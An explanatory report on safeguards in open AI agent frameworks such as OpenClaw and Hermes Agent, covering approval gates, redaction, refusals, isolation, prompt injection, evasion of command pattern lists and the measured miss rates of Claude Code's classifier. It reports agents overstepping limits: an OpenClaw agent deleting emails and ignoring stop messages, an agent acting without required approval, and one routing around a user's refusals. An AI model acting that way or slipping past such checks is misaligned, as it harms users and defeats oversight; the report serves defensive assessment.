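# Safeguards in open agent frameworks: approvals, secret redaction and refusals, and what remains when an operator removes them

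## Who the safeguards in an open agent are meant to stop

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can change things on a computer. The agent framework is the software that connects them. It sends the model the user's message, the earlier conversation and a description of the available tools. If the model's reply includes a tool call, such as one to run a shell command, edit a file, open a web page or send a message, the framework runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model answers the user without calling another tool. An open agent framework is one whose source code anyone may download, run and change.

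An approval gate in an open agent framework holds a proposed action until a person, a rule or a second model allows it. Secret redaction masks text that looks like a password or an access key. Isolation, enforced by the operating system, limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The model is also trained to refuse some requests, and the services the agent acts on may have checks that the agent's machine does not control. Each of these safeguards works against some people and not others, so knowing only that an installation has safeguards is not enough to tell whom they stop.

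### The parts of an installation

An agent framework is open source if anyone can read and edit its code, including the code of the approval gate. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and further train its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Those numbers hold what the model has learned, including its tendency to refuse certain requests. An open framework can call a closed model that stays on its owner's servers, and a closed product can run on an open-weight model. When both the framework and the weights are open, one person can change the framework's checks and the model's refusals.

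Where the model runs matters as much. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and the framework sends each prompt there, usually with an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. The provider sees the requests and can filter them or close the account. A local model runs on hardware the operator controls, with no provider in between. An open-weight model can be hosted or local.

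The operator is the person or organisation that installs, configures and runs the agent. Other people may be able to message it, such as colleagues in a group chat, family members or strangers who find the bot's name. Still others never message the agent but write material it reads, such as web pages, emails and shared documents.

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are two prominent open agent frameworks. OpenClaw became popular in early 2026 as a personal agent that runs continuously and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its inventor later joined OpenAI. Nous Research, an AI lab in New York, released Hermes Agent in February 2026. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, it later passed OpenClaw in the model platform OpenRouter's ranking of agents by the amount of text they process daily. Hermes runs locally or in the cloud, works with many models and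 writes its own skills, which are instruction files for tasks likely to recur.

The safeguards act at different points in the agent's cycle. A refusal happens in the model, before there is any tool call to inspect. The approval gate acts after the model has requested a tool and before the framework runs it. Redaction removes secrets from text on its way to a screen, a log or a chat. Isolation limits what the running tool, or the whole agent, can reach, regardless of what the model requested. A server-side control acts when the request arrives at a bank, a mail service or a code host.

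A refusal and a blocked command can look the same to a user. Nous Research's *Security*, the documentation page for Hermes, distinguishes a tool rejection, which means that the command did not run through that call, from a model's separate decision not to make the call. Changing the model does not change the terminal guard's rules, and someone who removes the guard still has whatever refusals the model came with.

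### Mistakes, injected instructions and other people

The simplest danger is a mistake, such as the model misreading a request and deleting the wrong folder. A crude check works fairly well against mistakes because nobody is trying to get around it, so it only has to catch the ordinary ways of writing a destructive command. Hermes compares shell commands with a list of dangerous patterns, including recursive deletion, disk formatting and database deletions without a condition. A match triggers either an approval prompt or a review by a second model.

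That reasoning fails under prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads and the model may follow them as if the operator had written them. The attacker can then influence the string that the gate inspects. A shell is a full programming language, so the same deletion can be written in indefinitely many ways, and no list of forbidden strings can cover them all. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, in a copy stored in July 2026, makes this argument and concludes that the gate catches a cooperative model's mistakes but not adversarial output.

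Both projects work against injection. With version 0.15.0 of 28 May 2026, described in Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.15.0 (2026.5.28)* (2026), Hermes began to scan recalled memories for known attack patterns. It also began to put markers around tool results, so that a malicious file cannot pass for the framework's own instructions. These measures make an attack harder, but they run inside the agent's process, and the scanner matches patterns, so the objection to the command list applies to it too. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* instead advises operators to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model and to limit the damage that could result. Neither project accepts a successful injection alone as a vulnerability report. The reporter has to show that it led to something more, such as a sandbox escape or an authorisation bypass.

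The safeguards are also meant to stop people who can misuse the agent just by messaging it. OpenClaw's maintainers describe most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." The defence is to restrict who can reach the agent, and OpenClaw's *Security* describes fairly strict defaults for this. On a regular installation, the gateway, the central process that receives messages and hands out work, accepts connections only from its own machine. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message, and groups must be on an allowlist. Exceptions include container images that expose the gateway by default and a few workspace channels that trust every member.

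OpenClaw and Hermes do very little to separate users once they are allowed to message an agent. Everyone who can message a tool-enabled OpenClaw agent shares the authority the operator gave it. By default, an agent that runs outside a sandbox can also list, read and search the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts. In Hermes, an adapter exposed to the network must refuse to work until it has an allowlist, and all callers on that list are equally trusted. In both systems, a session identifier only routes messages and grants no rights. A business that wants to keep two customers apart needs two installations, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

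The approval gate also does little to protect the machine's owner from a user in the chat. On messaging platforms, Hermes sends the details of a dangerous command to the chat and waits for the user there to reply. If the person who asked for the deletion is also the one who answers the prompt, they can approve their own request, and the gate only protects them from the model.

### The operator is the trusted party

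These safeguards don't stop the operator, and neither project claims that they do. OpenClaw's maintainers tell readers to treat anyone who can modify the gateway's stored state or configuration as a trusted operator. They call approvals for shell commands "guardrails for operator intent", and by default, a single trusted operator's commands run on the host without an approval prompt. They describe this default as an intentional choice about user experience and not, by itself, a vulnerability. An OpenClaw installation that never prompts for approval may therefore be unmodified.

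Hermes has a similar rule. Nous Research uses the term "trust envelope" for everything the operator implicitly gives the agent access to by running it, typically whatever the operator's own user account can reach. The project does not count an attack as a vulnerability if it works only for someone who can already write to the operator's configuration. It also does not count the effects of the operator disabling approvals.

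There is a good argument for this design, since a check inside a program cannot stop someone who can edit the program, and a project that promised otherwise would mislead its users. Most operators also want the check because a careless deletion would destroy their own files. But the argument leaves out people whom an operator might harm on purpose, and their protection has to come from elsewhere. Removing the approval gate crosses no boundary in either project's trust model, so an assessor can learn something from its absence about how the operator runs the machine, but not about what the operator could do to others before removing it.

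Anyone or anything with access has the trusted role, regardless of good faith or legal ownership. That can include a colleague with a login, malware, or an add-on the operator installed without reading it. Hermes plugins run with the agent's full privileges, and Hermes skills can execute arbitrary Python code as soon as they load, so Nous Research treats the operator's review before installation as the security boundary for both.

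An agent can come close to having the operator's control over its safeguards. By default, Hermes runs shell commands directly on the host, an arrangement that Nous Research lists as having no isolation. An injected command that managed to rewrite the configuration would have the operator's control over those safeguards. Hermes has some protection against this. Open Agent AI Security (2026), in an analysis dated 31 May 2026, found that the program locks the setting that bypasses approvals when it loads, so injected text cannot change it afterwards. This does not isolate the agent from the other files that the operator's account can change.

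Hermes refuses a short list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole file system, even when the operator has turned approvals off. No setting overrides this refusal, but the operator can still remove it by editing the source code. People who assess such systems should distinguish between a safeguard that no setting disables and one that the operator cannot remove, because operators of open software can remove any safeguard that runs in-process.

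Model refusals are a partial exception. A model may decline its own operator's request, and the provider of a hosted model may also block it. The operator can then switch to another model. Hermes partly automates this switch. Since version 0.15.0, the agent has moved to its fallback immediately when a provider blocks a request under its content policy. This helps operators whose harmless requests trip a filter, but it also means a task can continue after one provider has blocked it.

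### How the Hermes policy changed

At least for Hermes, the position that nothing inside the agent's process contains it is recent. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, in a copy from a mirror folder dated 18 April 2026, describes the approval system as "a core security boundary". The copy of 22 July reads, "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." It adds that the approval gate, redaction, pattern scanners and tool allowlists are not containment.

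Both texts come from mirror sites, so their dates are those of the copies, not of edits in the official repository. The analysis by Open Agent AI Security, dated 31 May, already cites the new wording by section number. If the April folder is dated correctly, the text was rewritten in the six weeks before that analysis.

The change narrowed what counts as a security flaw. Under the April text, a prompt injection that achieved a concrete bypass of the approval system was in scope for a private vulnerability report. Under the July text, the same bypass is out of scope, though Nous Research still welcomes it as an ordinary bug report. A user who relied on the approval gate as a barrier in April was relying on something the project had promised to defend. By July the project had withdrawn that promise, which required no change to the gate's code. In both versions, the agent is assumed to have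 one trusted operator, commands run directly on the host by default, and disabling approvals is treated as the operator's own choice.

The July text is the better guide to what the approval gate can do, because its argument about shell commands does not depend on how good the pattern list is. Nous Research has not updated all its documents to match. A November 2026 copy of the *Security* page still introduces command approval as one item in a survey of "every security boundary", though it warns further down that rules for blocking commands are no substitute for operating-system permissions and an isolated backend. An operator who reads only the opening will get the April view.

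On 28 April, the developer teknium1 turned off secret masking in tool output by default for new Hermes installations, while existing users who had explicitly turned it on kept it (*feat(security): make secret redaction off by default*, 2026). Nine days later, version 0.13.0 turned masking back on by default (Nous Research, *Hermes Agent v0.13.0 (v2026.5.7)*, 2026). Two unmodified installations from the same spring can therefore behave differently. Development has continued, with a test build of version 0.23.4 listed for 25 November in Releasebot's *Nous Research Release Notes* (2026), so any statement about Hermes's default behaviour needs to specify the version.

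### Who can switch off what

The table assumes that the operator also administers the machine. If an employer administers it and an employee only configures the agent, isolation can restrict the employee too. For the approval gate, "operator" is slightly too narrow, because Hermes also has a single-session bypass that works from messaging chats.

| Safeguard | Model's mistakes | Prompt injection | Other people who can message the agent | The operator | Who can switch it off |
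|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Stops those that match a rule or that a reviewer notices | Stops some; a reworded command may pass | Weak where the requester also answers the prompt | Does not stop | The operator; in Hermes, also a user for one session |
| Secret redaction | Stops many accidental disclosures | Weak; an attacker can change the form of the secret | Hides recognisable secrets from the chat | Does not stop | The operator |
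| Refusal | Stops some, if the model recognises the harm | Stops some | Stops some | Stops some requests until the operator changes the model | The operator, by choosing another model or altering open weights; the provider, for a hosted model |
| OS-level isolation | Limits the damage to what the agent can reach | Limits the damage in the same way | Limits the damage in the same way | Does not stop | Whoever administers the machine |
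| Server-side control | Stops actions that the service forbids | Stops the same actions | Stops the same actions | Stops the same actions, unless the operator also runs the service | Whoever administers the service or the account's permissions |

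## Listing the safeguards an installation has

Anyone judging an installation's safeguards first needs an inventory of them, a table with one row per safeguard. Each row records where the safeguard runs, its default setting, which actions it covers, who can turn it off and whether turning it off leaves a trace. On a real machine, each row should also record the current setting next to the default.

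Where a safeguard runs largely determines who can remove it. Its default setting helps an assessor tell whether someone switched it off or nobody ever switched it on. Coverage needs its own column because a safeguard may apply to one tool but not to another that does the same job. Traces of changes matter most when the assessor cannot simply take the operator's word. A trace can be a warning on the screen, a line in a configuration file or a log entry, but some changes are visible only in the source code.

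An inventory should record the framework's version first, because defaults change between releases. The configuration file may also differ from what the running program does. Hermes reads its list of permanently approved commands at startup, so an entry the operator has since deleted can stay in force until a restart. Where the documentation doesn't give a default or an off switch, the inventory should mark it as undocumented rather than include a guess that will later look like a finding.

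### A default Hermes installation

Nous Research lists eight layers in its security documentation for Hermes. The table applies the method to an installation with default settings, where shell commands run directly on the host. An MCP server is a program that gives the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and they often hold access keys. Context files are instruction files, usually in a project folder, that Hermes adds to the model's prompt.

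| Layer | Where it runs | Default | What it covers | Who can turn it off | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User authorisation | Hermes's messaging gateway | On; refuses anyone not listed or paired | Who can message the agent | The operator, for one platform or for all | A setting; also a log warning if the configuration file opens access to everyone |
| Dangerous command approval | Hermes's process, with a second model as reviewer | On; the second model decides clear cases | Shell commands that match listed patterns; whole scripts in some sessions | The operator; a user, for one session | A red banner and a status-bar warning for the session bypass; a configuration entry for a lasting change |
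| File write safety | Hermes's process | List of protected paths on; limit to chosen folders off, except in the official Docker image | Two file-editing tools, but not the shell | The operator can lift the folder limit; the protected paths have no documented off switch | The folder limit shows in the environment settings; a change to the protected paths shows in the source code |
| Container isolation | A container system or a cloud service | Off | Commands the agent runs | The operator | The configured place where commands run |
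| MCP credential filtering | Hermes's process, when it starts a local MCP server | On; passes a short list of harmless variables | Environment variables, and secrets in the server's error messages | The operator can pass further variables to a chosen server | The server's configuration entry |
| Context file scanning | Hermes's process | On | Known injection patterns in context files | No documented off switch | A notice for each blocked file while it works; no documented trace of removal |
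| Cross-session isolation | Hermes's process | On | Other sessions' data; storage paths of scheduled jobs | No documented off switch | None documented |
| Input sanitisation | Hermes's process | On | The working folder passed to the terminal tool | No documented off switch | None documented |

Container isolation is the only layer that does not depend on a check in Hermes's own code, and it is off by default. When it is on, Hermes skips its dangerous-command checks for commands in the container, on the assumption that they cannot harm the host, so the absence of approval prompts there may be normal. But the operator can forward credentials into the container, and a command that misuses them can do harm elsewhere without going through the usual pattern check. Deny rules still apply in containers, but there are none unless the operator writes them.

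In a messaging chat, Hermes saves the approval bypass with the session and keeps it across gateway restarts, so a recent restart does not mean that approvals are back on.

The documentation gives only one line each to cross-session isolation and input sanitisation. It says sessions cannot access each other's data. But on a default installation, shell commands from every session run under the same operating-system account, and Hermes keeps a database of past sessions in that account's home folder. A command from one session could probably read another session's data there. An assessor should test cross-session isolation before relying on it to keep two people's data apart.

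The list of eight layers is also incomplete. It omits general secret redaction, the model's refusals and any checks by outside services. It also omits Hermes protections that Nous Research describes elsewhere on the same page, including a guard against web requests to private network addresses and a startup scan for Python packages known to be compromised. The inventory needs rows for these too.

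The list of safeguards also needs a row for code that could undo the others. Hermes's gateway loads event hooks, which are small add-on programs, from a folder at startup. It loads them without approval, even in safe mode. The folder is not on the list of protected paths, so the agent's file-editing tools can ordinarily write to it. Because a hook runs inside the gateway's process with the gateway's privileges, a malicious one could alter the checks there. Nous Research tells operators to review each hook before adding it and to inspect the folder whenever they audit the installation.

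A table organised by safeguard can hide gaps between safeguards. One way to find them is to pick something worth protecting and list the agent's routes to it. For example, Hermes's file-editing tools always refuse to write to the file that lists the keys accepted for remote login to the machine. A shell command that redirects text into the same folder triggers an approval check. But in a local session, when a user who can answer approvals is present and typed the request, a script the agent writes can perform file operations without a prompt. The file's protection therefore depends on the tool, even though all three routes use the same operating-system account.

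### How other frameworks compare

This uneven coverage is common. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed the code, configuration, documentation and tests of 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. Each project had at least 100 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. In 152 of the projects, they found several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. In 123, they found that an action checked in interactive use might be reachable through another mode, such as an automatic one. These cases need review and are not confirmed vulnerabilities.

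Most projects had some control over these routes. Among the 152 with overlapping routes, 93.4% had approval or authorisation controls and 69.7% had sandboxing or another form of isolation. The 93.4% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the category includes ordinary API authentication as well as prompts that ask a person. Among projects where credentials could leak through configuration, 36.1% had no secret management or redaction. Roughly 30% of projects with file access or command execution did not sandbox it.

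Tests were rarer than controls, and only 8 of the 157 projects had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. Dai and colleagues give the example of Hermes, which has tests around its scheduled tools and bundled skills. They recommend defining each control by the action or asset it protects, and giving each high-authority route a test that fails if someone removes the control. These tests would also give assessors a trace that many safeguards now lack. The study's exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the categories changed during the review and the researchers did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed.

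*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) gives isolation figures for 70 projects from a list frozen on 23 March 2026. Of these, 17% had no isolation, 45% ran tools in a separate process, 31% used containers and 7% used WebAssembly sandboxes, which give code only specified capabilities. A separate process normally runs under the same user account as the agent and can reach the same files. Together with the projects that had no isolation, 62% therefore appear to have had no strong barrier between the agent's tools and the operator's data.

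Hu also found that 40% of the projects kept no record of security events, 35% had only basic logs, and 5% had records designed to reveal tampering. In many projects, an assessor who arrives after an incident would therefore have little evidence to examine. AI agents helped Hu search the repositories, while human researchers made the final coding decisions and rechecked 15 projects, with 94% initial agreement. Hu recorded the design visible in each project, which may differ from its default. A single label could mislead for Hermes, where containers are optional.

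Approvals can be compared with those in closed products and in systems that researchers have proposed. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposals that let users set their own permission policies. They looked for little work for the user, policies with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, meaning that the same action under the same rule always gets the same answer. Each proposal addressed at least one of the three, but none fully achieved them all. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

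They then tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. The agents tended either to prompt the user often or to let a language model decide with little visibility to the user. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though a permission was set to require approval. The researchers found the decision in their browser's developer console, where few users would look, and no setting turned this automatic review off. OpenAI's Codex had a visible setting for automatic review, which was off by default. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not revoke access to a folder once they had granted it, and old sessions kept that access when reopened.

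Hermes also lets a second model decide clear cases by default, so it shares some of the weaknesses that Michael and Roesner describe. But this arrangement is documented, and the operator can require a human to decide on every flagged command. An assessor can fill in most of the inventory for an open framework by reading its code and configuration, but may have to leave the columns on coverage and traces partly blank for a closed product.

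Public documents fill few of those blanks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what was public about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, without testing them. Of its 240 entries on safety, 135 had no public information. Nine agents had documented sandboxing or virtual machines, 25 had no disclosed internal safety results, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. The index's *Further Details* adds that, of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, four had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

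An empty entry in the Index means only that the researchers found no public information about a safeguard, which may still exist. The sample also leans heavily towards commercial products. Only seven of the 30 agents had open-source frameworks, and neither OpenClaw nor Hermes was among them.

### The settings people actually run

None of these surveys shows how many people run their agents with the safeguards on. Dai and colleagues note that they counted only what is visible in a repository, which may leave out deployment settings and provider-side controls. A project with a sandbox option counts the same whether all its users turn it on or none do. Default settings give some indication of use, but operators who find approval prompts tiresome have a reason to change them.

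Earlier work also offers limited insight into how developers interpret and respond to permission prompts, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. The paper describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. A configuration file with many custom rules may therefore provide less protection than it appears to.

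Researchers would need usage data, interviews or access to machines with the frameworks installed to learn which settings people run. Volunteers would probably be a biased sample, since someone who had removed the safeguards would have little reason to take part. The inventory avoids this problem for a single installation because the assessor can read the current settings and test them.

### Singapore's checklist for OpenClaw

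Operators can check such an inventory against official advice from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), dated 14 May, applies the country's governance framework for AI agents to OpenClaw, drawing on the experience of other government bodies and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It recommends limiting risk before deployment, keeping people accountable, using technical controls and training users, with stronger safeguards for businesses and public-facing services than for personal experiments.

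According to the case study, OpenClaw's configurations are "permissive by default", and the agent may take instructions from anyone in a shared channel such as Slack. OpenClaw's security documentation describes stricter defaults, with exceptions for some workspace channels. The two accounts may reflect different versions or channels. An assessor can determine which account fits a particular installation by recording each connected channel on its own row, with the people who can post there.

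IMDA wants the system, where possible, to enforce approvals for serious or irreversible actions, because a model may forget or bypass an instruction to ask first. It also wants kill switches, logging and limits on outgoing traffic to sit in a separate control layer that the agent cannot change. Most of Hermes's eight layers would fail this second requirement if it applied to them, because they run inside the agent's own process. An operator who administers the control layer could still switch it off, since the requirement only restricts what the agent can change.

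The checklist suggests several more rows, including one for the agent's credentials. IMDA recommends separate accounts for the agent, and a service that adds the real keys to outgoing requests so that the agent never holds them. Another row is for third-party skills, because Koi Security had counted 824 malicious ones on OpenClaw's public marketplace by mid-February 2026. The list should also include the software version, because a public database listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April, over ten of them critical. The row for logs should say where they are stored, because OpenClaw by default writes them to a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart.

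IMDA also asks operators to test controls by attempting things the agent should not be able to do, such as reading a file outside its permissions. To test approvals, it suggests asking the agent to clean up a folder. The agent should pause, show what it intends to delete and wait, and the tester should also check what happens after refusing approval. These tests belong in the inventory next to the setting they check, with the date and version, because a container or network rule can be in the configuration without being enforced.

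## Checking approval requirements

IMDA's folder test requires an agent to pause before it deletes anything. Whether Hermes pauses depends on a series of checks between the model's request and the shell. Some can block the command outright, and others can let it run without anyone's approval.

### One command through the Hermes gate

Suppose a user asks Hermes to tidy their home folder, and the model proposes a shell command that deletes the subfolder old-project. Suppose also that the command would run directly on the host, since Hermes skips most of these checks inside a container.

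Hermes first checks the command against a fixed blocklist of catastrophic actions, such as wiping the whole file system, overwriting a physical disk or starting a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine stops responding. Nous Research placed the blocklist ahead of the approval layer, so a command on it fails even if the user has chosen to always allow it. Hermes also rejects a command at this stage if it cannot determine where the quoted parts begin and end. The command to delete old-project passes both checks.

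Hermes next checks the command against the operator's deny rules, which are text patterns with wildcards. A new installation has none. Hermes tests each rule against the command as written and against tidied versions of it, so splitting a forbidden word with quotation marks does not hide it. It also checks commands run through common programs that start other programs. If a rule matches, the agent receives an error with an instruction not to retry or rephrase the command.

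Hermes then checks the command against its list of dangerous patterns, which includes recursive deletion, changes to system configuration, stopping system services, and feeding a download straight into a shell. Deleting old-project matches because it is a recursive deletion. In manual mode, Hermes always asks for approval when a command matches. A command that matches nothing runs immediately in every mode.

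The mode determines what happens to a match. In the default mode, smart, a second model assesses the risk and can approve the command once, deny it, or leave an uncertain case to the user. In manual mode, every match goes to the user, and with approvals off, the command runs.

If the user has to decide, Hermes shows the command and the reason it matched. The user can allow it once, allow the pattern for the rest of the session, always allow it or deny it. Hermes waits 300 seconds by default and then denies the command. The expired prompt cannot be reopened, and Hermes tells the agent not to retry on its own in that turn, so a user who comes back late has to make the request again. In scheduled jobs and other sessions where no one can answer, Hermes denies the command immediately by default.

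The answer "always" adds an entry to a permanent allowlist, and Hermes silently approves later commands that match it. An entry can be an exact command, a wildcard pattern or the name of the rule that matched. A rule name is the broadest, because it covers every command that triggers the rule. It also applies to scheduled jobs, even when the operator has set those jobs to deny dangerous commands, so choosing "always" once could authorise an unattended deletion months later. An assessor should check the allowlist as well as the mode, because a strict mode gives little protection if the allowlist already contains the rules that catch dangerous commands.

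Hermes can also search the last 90 days of approved commands and suggest allowlist entries. It applies only the entries the operator picks. It never suggests entries for recursive deletion or other classes of destructive commands, however often the user has approved them.

### What the off setting removes

Turning approvals off removes the prompts for matching commands and the second model's review. It also removes the approval some sessions require before a whole script runs, and the confirmation Hermes otherwise requests before a tool on an untrusted MCP server changes something. The setting applies to every chat and scheduled job in that Hermes profile, but the bypass a user can switch on from a chat applies only to that chat.

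The fixed blocklist, the operator's deny rules and a guard that stops the agent from shutting down its own gateway all remain. Hermes also still requests approval before making a call that would exceed an MCP server's declared spending limit or giving a payment card to a web page. An operator can therefore run without prompts and still forbid particular commands. But with no deny rules, the blocklist is the only part of this gate that can stop an ordinary shell command, and it would not protect old-project.

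### Why the pattern list stays incomplete

Nous Research argues in its policy that a shell can express the same deletion in indefinitely many ways. Even when nobody has tried to disguise a command, its text often does not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises whatever code is in the script. Nous Research lists scripts, variables, aliases and renamed programs among the things that Hermes's deny rules do not fully resolve.

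Reading the script would help, but Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, shows that no general procedure can decide what every program will do when it runs. Any checker must therefore let some harmful programs through, block some harmless ones, or leave some undecided.

The release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) list separate fixes to its approval checks, including for commands hidden in shell wrappers, words split across lines and abbreviated options that run code inline. Earlier versions had these gaps, and the length of the list suggests that there will be more.

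A broader list would catch more but also interrupt more ordinary work. If Hermes asked about every Python script, a programmer would see frequent prompts. An allowlist of permitted commands fails more safely, because a command the operator forgot to include leads to a question or a refusal. However, an allowlist that includes Python in effect permits anything Python can do.

### OpenClaw's approvals on the host

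OpenClaw has its own approval system for commands that leave the sandbox and run on a real machine. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command runs only if the policy, the allowlist and, where required, the user all permit it. There is one policy in OpenClaw's main configuration and another in a file on the machine where the command will run. The stricter one applies, so a machine can still require approval even if someone loosens the main configuration. An elevated mode skips approvals.

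The August release narrowed reusable approvals. They can be limited to exact arguments in one working folder, and before running an approved script, OpenClaw checks that its contents haven't changed. This check detects edits to the script itself, but not changes in other code that the script loads. Recurring jobs can have standing permissions, which the operator can inspect and revoke. A Hermes allowlist entry that names a whole rule is much broader than any of these.

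By default, though, OpenClaw runs host commands without prompts. According to a May 2026 copy of its documentation, both policies must allow this, and both do until the operator tightens one. OpenClaw's mechanism is more precise than Hermes's, but an operator who never changes the settings gets no benefit from it.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a classifier model, rather than a person, allows or blocks most risky actions. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project folder run without this check. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier.

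The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent cannot argue the classifier into approving an action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where injected instructions are most likely to be. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision on each action and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step.

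Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

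The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use, but it more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user asked Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

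The 17% figure is nine actions out of 52. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, which doesn't account for any differences between Anthropic's employees and other users. Anthropic also measured its own product, with a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6, and later versions may do better or worse. The company recommends auto mode over turning off all checks, but warns against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

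When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in default mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. A downloaded project's settings files cannot turn on auto mode or the mode that bypasses permissions.

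Hermes's smart mode also uses a second model, but only to assess commands that have already matched a pattern. Claude Code's classifier covers everything outside the exempted categories, so a dangerous command with unfamiliar wording still reaches it. Anthropic's miss rate therefore doesn't apply to Hermes, and Nous Research's documentation has no equivalent figure.

### Labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework

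Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes an experimental system called FIDES that tracks where information came from. Each piece of content has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, private or tied to a user's identity). When the agent combines several pieces, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind. Developers specify which labels a tool will accept, and the framework checks them before the tool runs.

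Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on a public site. An attacker hides an instruction in a report, telling the agent to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The report counts as untrusted and the file as private. If the model follows the instruction and reads the file, its context becomes private, but the tool for posting public comments accepts only public material. The framework therefore blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it, depending on the settings. This works however the instruction is worded, even if nobody recognises the attack.

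Labels protect much less against accidental mistakes by the model. If a trusted user asks the model to delete one folder and it deletes another, the mistake may not involve any untrusted or private information. Labels can also be too strict. Once an untrusted email enters the context, everything the agent does afterwards in that run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the email from the context. An agent that cleans up an inbox would soon be unable to use any tool that requires trusted content.

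The labels also work only if developers apply them. Microsoft treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted, which is cautious, but also as public, so if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads secrets, the confidentiality check will not stop those secrets from leaving. In the June 2026 copy of the documentation, the feature is available only in Python and developers have to opt in.

### An instruction to ask first

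All these systems check the action in code outside the main model. Many users instead write an instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything". The model will often comply, but nothing blocks the action if it doesn't.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, publicised a case of this on 23 February 2026. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she said she had told her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the framework shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's limits. The agent lost her instruction during compaction and began deleting emails.

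Yue sent several messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. The accounts all rely on Yue's posts, so the extent of the loss is unclear, but they all describe the instruction failing in the same way.

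Developers can make such failures less likely. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open coding agent that repeats relevant instructions at particular moments in a long session, because models tend to stop following instructions from its start. The model may still ignore these reminders, so any action where a mistake would be serious also needs a separate approval system in code, which OpenDev has.

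An approval gate might not have saved Yue's emails. No pattern on Hermes's published list covers deletion through a mail program, so under the default settings that command would probably run without a prompt. The operator would have needed a deny rule for deleting mail, or a mail account the agent could read but not change. An assessor who finds "always ask before deleting" in an agent's instructions should look for a rule that would stop each kind of deletion. If there isn't one, the inventory should record the instruction as a request to the model.

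### How people answer approval prompts

The protection an approval requirement gives depends on how carefully people review the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 people, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, who could choose several answers, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The volunteers were describing their own habits, so the true level of care may well be lower.

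Among practitioners, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Time pressure works against this, and one interviewee described skipping review entirely to meet a deadline a few hours away. Another refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by a different route. He could not tell whether the new route respected his refusals. After a user denies a command, the agent may still pursue the same goal in another way.

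Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, directly observed the decisions of participants with no professional software background during a simulated day. The task required 11 of the day's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group was asked to approve each action individually. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never allow" for each.

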